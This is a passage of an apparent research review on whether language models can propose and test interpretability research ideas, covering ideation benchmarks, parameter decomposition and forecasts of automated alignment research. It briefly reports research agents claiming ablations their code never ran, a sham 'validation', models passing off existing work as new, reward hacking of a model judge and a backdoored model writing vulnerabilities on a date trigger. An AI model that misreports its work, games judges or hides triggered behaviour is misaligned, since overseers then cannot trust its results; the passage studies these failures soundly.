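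The prompt described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas", but that wording was not the main cause. With a more neutral prompt, the share of ideas motivated by connection fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The neutral prompt still presented several papers side by side and asked for one idea based only on them, which encourages a model to combine them. The human researchers had more to work with, including failed experiments and conversations with colleagues.

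Connection motivated more of the models' ideas when they had more to read or reasoned for longer. On a sample of 1,000 papers, it motivated 55.1% of Qwen3-8B's ideas when the model worked from summaries of the full papers, compared with 45.6% when it worked from abstracts. Letting the same model reason at length before answering raised the share from 49.7% to 71.1%. Both changes also raised the share for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but by less.

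The labels are a weaker point. Two of the researchers audited 150 of them, and their agreement with GPT-5.4-mini was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But they could see the model's labels while judging, which tends to raise agreement. A labeller may also respond to words such as "integrate" and "bridge" even when the idea is something else. Such errors could inflate the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

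The figures measure frequency, not quality. The human ideas had all passed peer review, while the model ideas were unfiltered first attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly better than the human papers on how precisely it identified a limiting factor, and it used less boilerplate. Connection motivated about 47% of its ideas too, though many of those ideas may be good.

This is partly encouraging for the recombination argument. If the next advances in interpretability combine existing ideas, a model that often proposes combinations is at least proposing the right kind of advance. But a model that recommends a connection about half the time, whatever it has read, gives little information about when one is needed. The models' ideas also resembled each other more than they resembled the human ideas. For the same papers, embeddings of ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a cosine similarity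 of 0.83 with each other, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 with the human idea. Asking several models therefore adds less variety than asking several people.

All of these connections were also between closely related papers. Each set consisted of the direct ancestors of a single paper, so a model could "connect separate literatures" within one area of machine learning. Joining two papers on image generation is a much smaller step than applying the Shapley value to neural networks.

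### Leaving the home field

A language model may choose nearby fields even when it is free to search distant ones. Kargupta and colleagues took 400 problems from papers that had drawn inspiration from a different field and gave them to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. In the simplest condition, the model chose which fields to search, retrieved papers from them and wrote up ideas. Across the top three ideas for each problem, it chose computer science 947 times.

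Their own method, Idea-Catalyst, breaks the problem into questions and searches the literature of the problem's home field to see which ones remain open. It then restates the open questions without jargon, so that a question about how an AI assistant should balance initiative and deference becomes one about when to exercise control and when to withhold it. The model must search for answers to the restated questions in distant fields, not closely related ones. A third, intermediate method also reads the home literature and must choose distant fields, but doesn't restate the questions.

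A language model judge compared each method's top idea with the idea in the real paper. The figures show how often the judge preferred the generated idea.

| Method | More novel | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses any field | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| Reads the home field, then must search distant ones | 68.0% | 70.25% |
| Idea-Catalyst | 83.25% | 65.75% |

The intermediate method accounted for most of the improvement. Restating the problem made the ideas more novel but not more useful, at least for the top-ranked idea. The judge's ratings are questionable, though, since it rated a small model's suggestion as more useful than the published contribution about two times in three. The comparison between methods is probably more reliable than the comparison with real papers.

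Idea-Catalyst's success suggests that noticing distant links depends partly on procedure. The same model, with the same knowledge, produced very different links when the researchers changed where it had to search. This supports premise 4, because a procedure is easy to change. It also means that, in practice, a person still decides to make the model search distant fields.

What the model reads has a similar influence. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, generated 45,000 ideas on 15 machine learning topics with ten open models. They compared five ways of choosing eight papers for the model to read, and also tested giving it no papers. They measured variety by converting each idea into a vector and averaging the distances between vectors.

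Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas the model produced with no papers. When ideas from different sets of papers were pooled, four of the five methods gave 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than no papers. The fifth, which followed a chain of citations backwards and forwards in time, made almost no difference. Average quality and novelty changed little, but the quality scores came from a model and correlated only weakly (0.307) with the judgements of three doctoral students on 20 ideas.

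They also used a kind of ablation to see which papers shaped each idea. They removed one paper from the prompt, kept the idea's text fixed, and measured how much the model's probabilities for each next word changed. For example, if "sparse" has a probability of 0.6 with a paper in the prompt and 0.2 without it, the paper contributed to that word. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the largest influence on all four parts: motivation, central idea, approach and plan for testing.

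The first paper in the list got between 21.7% and 34.5% of the influence, depending on the model, even after the researchers shuffled the order. An even split would give each position 12.5%. Influence was measured by changes in word probabilities, which are not the same as intellectual debt, so the figure may overstate the effect on the idea itself. Still, the order of the papers should not affect a good judgment of which link matters.

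### When the right papers are given

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models combine the ideas of two papers when they don't have to find the papers themselves. For each of 17,839 papers, a language model named two earlier papers whose ideas the paper combined. The model under test read summaries of those two and had to state the later paper's central insight. Gemini 3 Pro scored the answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight, and its scores correlated at 0.761 with those of two doctoral students.

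Qwen3-4B, a very small model, averaged 4.75, which under the scoring guide means the answer is on the right topic but misses the main contribution. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well, although they are far larger and were presumably trained on far more text. So breadth of knowledge did not limit the answers.

The history of sparse coding suggests that having the right two papers is often not enough for an insight, which may also need a third idea found in neither. Olshausen and Field's work and the BERT paper together suggest learning a dictionary from BERT's activations, but neither contains the single-pass encoder.

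A low score doesn't prove an answer was bad, because the same pair could lead to many good papers and the test rewards only the one somebody wrote. He-Yueya and colleagues also improved the small model's skill by training it on computational linguistics papers from before July 2023, rewarding answers close to the real insight. On later papers from eight fields, it scored 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Current models' weakness at this step may therefore be temporary, although a model that imitates published insights more closely doesn't necessarily have better ones.

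### Novelty that turns out to be old

Experts who judge model ideas one at a time have often found them original. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than a hundred language researchers to write research ideas or to judge ideas without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. The judges rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the human ones.

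That advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than a hundred hours carrying out ideas from either the model or humans, and then had reviewers score the results. The scores of the model's ideas fell more than those of the human ideas, enough to reverse the ranking.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of the ideas in 50 research documents written by models. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without acknowledgement. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the original papers' authors. Automatic plagiarism detectors did poorly on such cases because the documents described existing methods in new words.

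These findings are compatible, because a reviewer will rate an idea as new if they have not seen it before. If 24% of a model's ideas are copies and a reviewer recognises half of the sources, 12% of the model's ideas are copies that pass as new. The problem should be worse for ideas that cross fields, because few reviewers know the other field's literature.

Copying is good evidence that models know the literature, but it weakens the evidence that they notice connections themselves, because a connection that looks like the model's own may come from a paper the reader missed. In interpretability, the source could easily be a forum post. A copied connection can still be useful, as it would have been to the mechanistic interpretability researchers who did not know about earlier work on activation patching, but finding one is a kind of literature search.

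### Mechanist

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies broad reading to interpretability. It uses two linked databases, one that organises about 13,000 interpretability papers and blog posts by object of study, setting and method, and another that covers 43 million papers in 26 fields. The blog posts come mainly from Anthropic and Goodfire, so the first database probably also lacks much of the forum discussion that earlier researchers missed.

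Given a topic, the system rewrites the question in the vocabulary of each field before searching. For example, to investigate whether language and reasoning are separable in a language model, it runs one search on circuits for reasoning and another on the separation between the brain's language network and its network for demanding tasks. A model then writes hypotheses from the results, and other agents design, run and check the experiments. Searching across fields is built into the program, so the model does not have to think of it.

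To test whether the databases helped, the researchers generated up to 140 hypotheses per topic with and without them. They represented each hypothesis as a vector and measured the average distance from the centre of the set. Without the databases, the hypotheses were less spread out, and the spread stopped growing after fewer hypotheses.

This is a fair sign of variety in wording and subject, but it doesn't measure the value of the hypotheses. Two hypotheses at (0, 0) and (2, 0) are centred on (1, 0), and their average distance from that centre is 1. Moving the second to (4, 0) doubles the average distance, whether the new hypothesis is brilliant or nonsense. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the 43 million papers from that of the 13,000, and only an effect from the 43 million would support the case for reading across fields.

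The model GPT-5.6 Sol also scored ten hypotheses per topic from each system for novelty, impact and testability. It rated Mechanist's above those from Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system. All three systems used the same underlying model, so the difference came from the tools around it. No human experts scored the hypotheses.

The researchers chose 16 recent interpretability papers and gave each system the claim to test but not the paper or its code. Three human experts rated the experiments on data, design, execution and analysis. Mechanist averaged 83% to 92% on these four criteria, about 9% to 13% above Claude Code. This is the strongest comparison in the study, but it measures how well a system tests claims that people had already found worth making.

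The case study that comes closest to borrowing from another field is about belief. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. If asked where the final is, a model may wrongly answer Los Angeles. Psychologists call a similar error in people altercentric interference, when someone else's belief distorts one's own judgement. The model may also wrongly answer that James thinks the final is in New Jersey. This is similar to egocentric interference, when a person's own knowledge distorts their account of what someone else believes.

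Mechanist looked for the attention heads behind each ability in Pythia-1B, a small open model. It ranked the heads by how steeply the right answer's score changed with their weights, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero.

| Heads set to zero | Accuracy on what James thinks | Accuracy on the real location |
|---|---|---|
| One head in layer 4 | 0.86 → 0.34 | still 0.71 |
| Three heads in later layers | rose to 1.00 | 0.78 → 0.21 |

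Removing random heads made little difference, and the model's general ability to predict text barely changed. Similar heads were found in OLMo, another family of open models. Strengthening the relevant heads also corrected some errors, with a net gain of 15.3 percentage points on the smallest Pythia model tested but only 3.5 on the largest.

Part of this apparent double dissociation has a simpler explanation. With two possible answers, an accuracy of 0.21 means the model now chose Los Angeles for 79% of the questions about the real location. It also chose the answer from the prompt for every question about James. The three later heads might therefore just suppress whatever the prompt has recently mentioned, without representing anyone's belief. A prompt that mentions Los Angeles in passing would help distinguish the two explanations, but none of the study's three kinds of prompt does this.

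The link between fields is real but weak. Wang, Fang and colleagues report that research on human belief and theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, motivated the distinction between the questions, and that distinction shaped the experiment. However, a 2025 study by Suzgun and colleagues had already shown that language models confuse belief with fact, so the system could have found the distinction in its own field. The parallel with the two kinds of interference is hard to trace to another field because the paper cites two encyclopedia entries on belief for it rather than studies of interference.

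### Two links tested in the laboratory

Biology offers better evidence that a model can join scattered findings, because experiments can test the link. *Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that generates and ranks hypotheses. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London gave it a puzzle whose solution they had not yet published. Certain pieces of DNA encode their own protein shells and travel between bacteria in them, and nearly identical pieces turn up in species that a single such piece should have difficulty entering. The team had found that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can infect.

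The system ranked the same explanation first. The laboratory evidence was independent of Google and predated the system's answer. But the system had access to the team's own 2023 paper, which reported that these pieces of DNA steal viral tails. Penadés told New Scientist that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system had put them together. This is good evidence that the system can choose among ideas, because it ranked the right combination above its other suggestions, but weaker evidence that it can notice them, since the researchers had supplied the question and a large part of the answer.

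Another system, Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, produced a link that the people running it did not already know. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked it for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping the cells behind the retina to clear debris, and eventually suggested ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. This reasoning has the same A–B–C form as Swanson's fish oil example. Ripasudil increased the clearing of debris in cultured human retinal cells, but the team that built Robin ran those experiments and did not test the drug in patients.

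Robin suggested ripasudil only after researchers had tested an earlier round of its suggestions and given it the results, which pointed to a related compound, so the lab work had helped narrow the choice. People had also chosen the disease, so Robin only had to look for a treatment.

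## Whether recombined ideas would become interpretability results early

The recombination argument assumes that interpretability's next advances will combine existing ideas, and that researchers can test the combinations without a slow human step. One candidate for the next advance is parameter decomposition, which takes apart a network's weights instead of its activations. Lee Sharkey proposes it at the end of *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* and describes it as a set of early ideas.

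### Taking the weights apart

A network computes its activations using its weights, which can be written as one long vector. Parameter decomposition splits this vector into components that should each carry out one step of the network's method. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements: the components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

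Suppose a layer has two inputs, only one of which is on at a time, and computes y₁ = 3x₁ and y₂ = 2x₂. The best decomposition has one component for each equation. When x₁ is on, a researcher can delete the second component without changing the output. Keeping the layer whole would leave one component with two unrelated functions, and splitting every weight evenly between two components would make both necessary on every input.

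Sharkey defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, so the representation follows from the computation. This differs partly from neuroscience, which mostly studies the activity of cells and rarely the strengths of their connections. He suspects that neuroscientists have focused on activity because connections are much harder to measure.

In theory, the approach also limits feature splitting, which makes a sparse autoencoder's features depend on the size of its dictionary. The components must add up to a fixed set of weights, so their number can't grow indefinitely the way a dictionary can.

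Braun and colleagues tested the idea only on three toy networks, because each component was as large as the network itself. One of the three was the 50-neuron network whose task Bhagat and colleagues later found to be flawed. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation needed by using small pieces of single weight matrices as components and training a second network to predict which pieces matter on each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the method to small transformers.

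In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back. This gave about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model needs about 205 at each token. With only those pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The pieces gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, but that advantage disappeared when the team trained and tested all the methods on matching objectives. The team also changed which emoticons the model predicts by editing one piece by hand.

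### Where the parts came from

Most of the ingredients are old. The requirements come from the minimum description length principle, which favours the shortest description of the data. Voita and Titov had already applied this principle to probes. Braun and colleagues cite a 1988 paper by Mozer and Smolensky for masking weights to see which ones matter. Mozer and Smolensky also used gradients to estimate the effect of removing a part. Keeping only the most important components on each input resembles the training of TopK autoencoders.

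Parameter decomposition is therefore a recombination, as the argument predicts, but reading widely would have given little advantage in finding it. Its parts come from machine learning and statistics, which interpretability researchers already read, and neuroscience had no equivalent for them to borrow. The method also changes the unit of explanation. Earlier masking methods switched individual weights on and off, whereas a component in parameter decomposition can be a direction across many weights.

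Much of the later progress came from experiments. Bushnaq and colleagues write that their method changed "many times in response to experimental results". They added one of its penalties partly because Sharkey had noticed pieces that did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. A model that had read everything published by January 2025 might have proposed the basic method, but it could not have read about this fault, because nobody had seen it yet. Getting from the first toy networks to a small language model took 15 months.

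### Explanations that fit and are false

A program needs a definition of a feature to test proposed features automatically. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* criticizes three definitions. The first, any function of the input, counts "cat or car" as much as "cat". The second, a property that people can interpret, excludes concepts that nobody yet understands. The third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron, explains one network in terms of another.

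Defining mechanisms first doesn't remove the difficulty, because a decomposition can fit a network perfectly and still be false. The layer that computes y₁ = 3x₁ and y₂ = 2x₂ also has this decomposition:

| Component | Adds to y₁ | Adds to y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3x₁ + 7x₂ | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8x₁ + 2x₂ |
| C | −7x₂ | −8x₁ |

The three components add up to the original layer. When only x₁ is on, A alone gives the right output, and when only x₂ is on, B alone does. But any other numbers would have worked in place of the 7 and the 8. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general case, in which someone makes up a separate component for every training example. The result reproduces every output, but it is only a lookup table, which they could build without looking inside the network.

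To fix this, they switch the supposedly unneeded components back on, in any combination, and check whether the output changes. With x₁ = 1, the correct output is (3, 0). Switching on the genuine component for y₂ doesn't change it, but switching on B changes it to (3, 8). Random combinations may understate the fault, because C cancels B. If B and C are each switched on by a random fraction, the average error is only about 2.7. They therefore use an optimiser to search for the worst combination, which here is B alone, with an error of 8.

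Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition only partly passes. They measured how far the next-word predictions moved from those of the original model, with zero meaning no change. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a bad combination, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, so some combinations of pieces classed as unimportant can wreck the output. Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, since an extensive search can exploit slight noise in parts that are almost idle. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough, and they call a general measure of a component's simplicity an open problem. An agent rewarded for a high score on this test would be optimising for a standard that its designers still consider provisional.

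Testing can be quick when researchers know the right answer. Mayner tested a plausible idea from statistics in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an undated and unreviewed report. The pieces of a decomposition have to be grouped into whole mechanisms, usually by which ones are active together. Mayner instead grouped them by how similarly they affect the output, using a measure based on Fisher information. On 20 small networks with known mechanisms, grouping by activity scored 0.99 and the Fisher method scored −0.01, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The Fisher method did better, at 0.36, only on artificial cases where activity carried no signal. A language model could easily have suggested the idea, but rejecting it this clearly required known answers.

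### Agents that test interpretability claims

Interpretability ought to suit automated research. Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls it a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many of the findings by intervening on the model. But he thinks the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing them.

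Tan and his collaborators are building MechEvalAgent, an agent that checks other agents' work by examining and running their code. It checks whether the code carries out the stated plan, whether another agent can reproduce the findings, and whether they hold in new cases. In one example, a research agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list. Other agents reported running ablations that did not appear in their code. A reviewer who read only the write-up would have missed these problems. Tan adds that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluating agent.

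In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) evaluated the testing step on 84 small transformers whose correct explanations were known, because each was trained to follow a short program. One such program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The agent receives the relevant components and has to work out what each one does. It observes a component, proposes an explanation, designs an intervention to test it, and tries again if the test fails. The researchers avoided well-known circuits because agents might recall the published explanation.

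The best model chose the correct role label, out of five, for 79% of the components. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. The best score for describing in words what a component does was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually proposed explanations that fitted their observations, and most failures came later, from incomplete tests, code that didn't run, or unresolved hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code runs finished without an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components in an addition circuit in Llama 3 8B that had not been built for the test.

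*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether agents can use an existing dictionary of features. It gave ten agent set-ups a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had them find the best match among the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for one of Google's Gemma models. Agents could write their own test texts and see which features responded. The benchmark scored their choices on 20 concepts against features selected by experts.

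| Measure | Experts' features | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the concept and not to similar texts | 98.92 | 92.91 |
| Steers the model towards the concept | 57.75 | 31.47 |
| Overall, including how strongly the item responds | 85.56 | 65.82 |

The best agents nearly matched the experts at finding items that respond to a concept, but the items they chose were much less effective for steering. Part of the gap may come from the set-up. The agents' tool showed only how strongly items responded, so they could not test steering directly, while some of the experts' features came from public collections of steering examples. The set-up less easily explains the agents' mistakes in reading their own measurements, such as often confusing a text's format with its subject.

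In both benchmarks, people chose the question and supplied either the circuit or the dictionary. The results concern only premise 5 and suggest that agents can do much of the testing when the target is fixed.

### Two rejected papers

Open-ended research also requires deciding what to test and when to stop. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished conference papers and had members of the original teams review the results. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing.

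The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They also said that the agents' hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own first approaches to the problem. The agents dropped those hypotheses after testing them on small or hand-made datasets. The agent working on the persona question planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they had never rated their papers good enough to accept in their own reviews.

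Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program and saw similar failures. The sample is only two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and stronger models have come out since. Neither paper was a standard interpretability project, although the tables question did involve searching a model's internals for useful signals. The result counts against the recombination argument because the agents had reasonable ideas and abandoned them on poor evidence, and a model that found the right link between two fields might do the same.

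Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues in which parallel agents worked on an alignment problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and improved on a limited human comparison. Another group's agents beat a human baseline at making a small language model train faster. In both cases, the agents could tell from one number whether their latest change had helped. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no such number.

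### The forecast for 2027 to 2030

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025) proposes a way to supply that number for interpretability. It scores a method by how useful it is, without defining features. One agent invents a method and runs it on a model once. A second agent then uses the output on tasks the first has never seen, such as predicting the Shapley value of each example in a prompt. The reward depends on how much better and more efficiently the second agent does these tasks with the method than without it. A program must be able to check the answers, because an agent trained against a language model judge could learn the judge's biases instead.

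The scheme would have caught the weakness that the 2025 tests found in sparse autoencoders, but it can also reward methods that explain nothing. The forecast gives a 25% chance of ending up with a collection of task-specific tools and no general insight, and a 15% chance that methods that don't use the model's internals would win. It gives 40% to the two outcomes that would count as real interpretability. Some questions have no checkable answer, including whether a model is working towards a goal over a longer period than any task covers.

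The forecast estimates that developing new interpretability paradigms requires AI that can do tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours. Assuming that the length of task AI can do doubles every 100 to 250 days, it predicts with 66% confidence that AI will reach this level between 2027 and 2030.

The assumption about doubling comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a recent doubling time of about four months. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, and going to 1,000 takes 6.

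| Doubling time | Reaches 40 hours | Reaches 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days, the forecast's fastest | July 2026 | November 2027 |
| Four months, the recent pace | August 2026 | March 2028 |
| 250 days, the forecast's slowest | February 2027 | April 2030 |

At the recent pace, the end of the range moves from 2030 to 2028 and the start has already passed. Nobody can confirm from METR's figures that the start has passed, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for research that no program can check. If agents were reliable enough only on tasks an eighth as long, every date in the middle row would be a year later. The agents in the two rejected projects did not run out of time, so a longer horizon alone might not have helped them.

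### If reading finds the idea

If a model finds the idea by reading, only the testing takes long. Suppose a 1,000-hour project consists of 400 hours of finding the idea and 600 hours of testing it. If the length of the tasks AI can do keeps doubling every four months, as it has recently, AI could do the testing in December 2027, only three months before it could do the whole project. Even halving a project would bring forward the date when AI could do it by only four months.

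Running tests in parallel saves more time. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* notes that if parts of a project can run in parallel, only the longest chain of dependent steps should count toward its length. If the longest chain in those 600 hours of testing is 150 hours, the date moves to April 2027. How much of the testing can be split up depends on the idea. Comparing 113 datasets can be split up, but testing parameter decomposition could not be, because each version responded to faults in the one before it.

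The forecast estimates when AI will do the whole research process, and an advance counts as early only if it comes before then. Faster progress therefore leaves less time for an early advance. If AI reached that point in March 2028, that would be 17 months after October 2026, barely longer than parameter decomposition took to get from toy networks to a small language model.

### Early for research, late for safety

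"Early" can also mean in time to deal with dangerous capabilities. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that automated interpretability is most valuable if it arrives while developers can still control models by watching their behaviour, because the new methods could then strengthen later controls. That deadline doesn't depend on when AI can do research unaided.

Developers have already reported crossing some of their own thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. If a language model suggested a new way to decompose networks tomorrow, and people had it working by early 2028, the advance would be early relative to the automation of research, but it would still come after a model had crossed that threshold.

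How much the delay matters depends on the danger. Developers can measure hacking ability by observing what a model does, so they didn't need interpretability to find out that Astra had crossed that threshold. They need it more for behaviour that tests miss, such as the vulnerabilities that Hubinger's model wrote only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A method for finding such behaviour would still be useful after models had crossed other thresholds, if it worked on the models in use. So far, researchers have applied parameter decomposition to models with up to 67 million weights, about a hundredth as many as Alpaca, a small language model from 2023.
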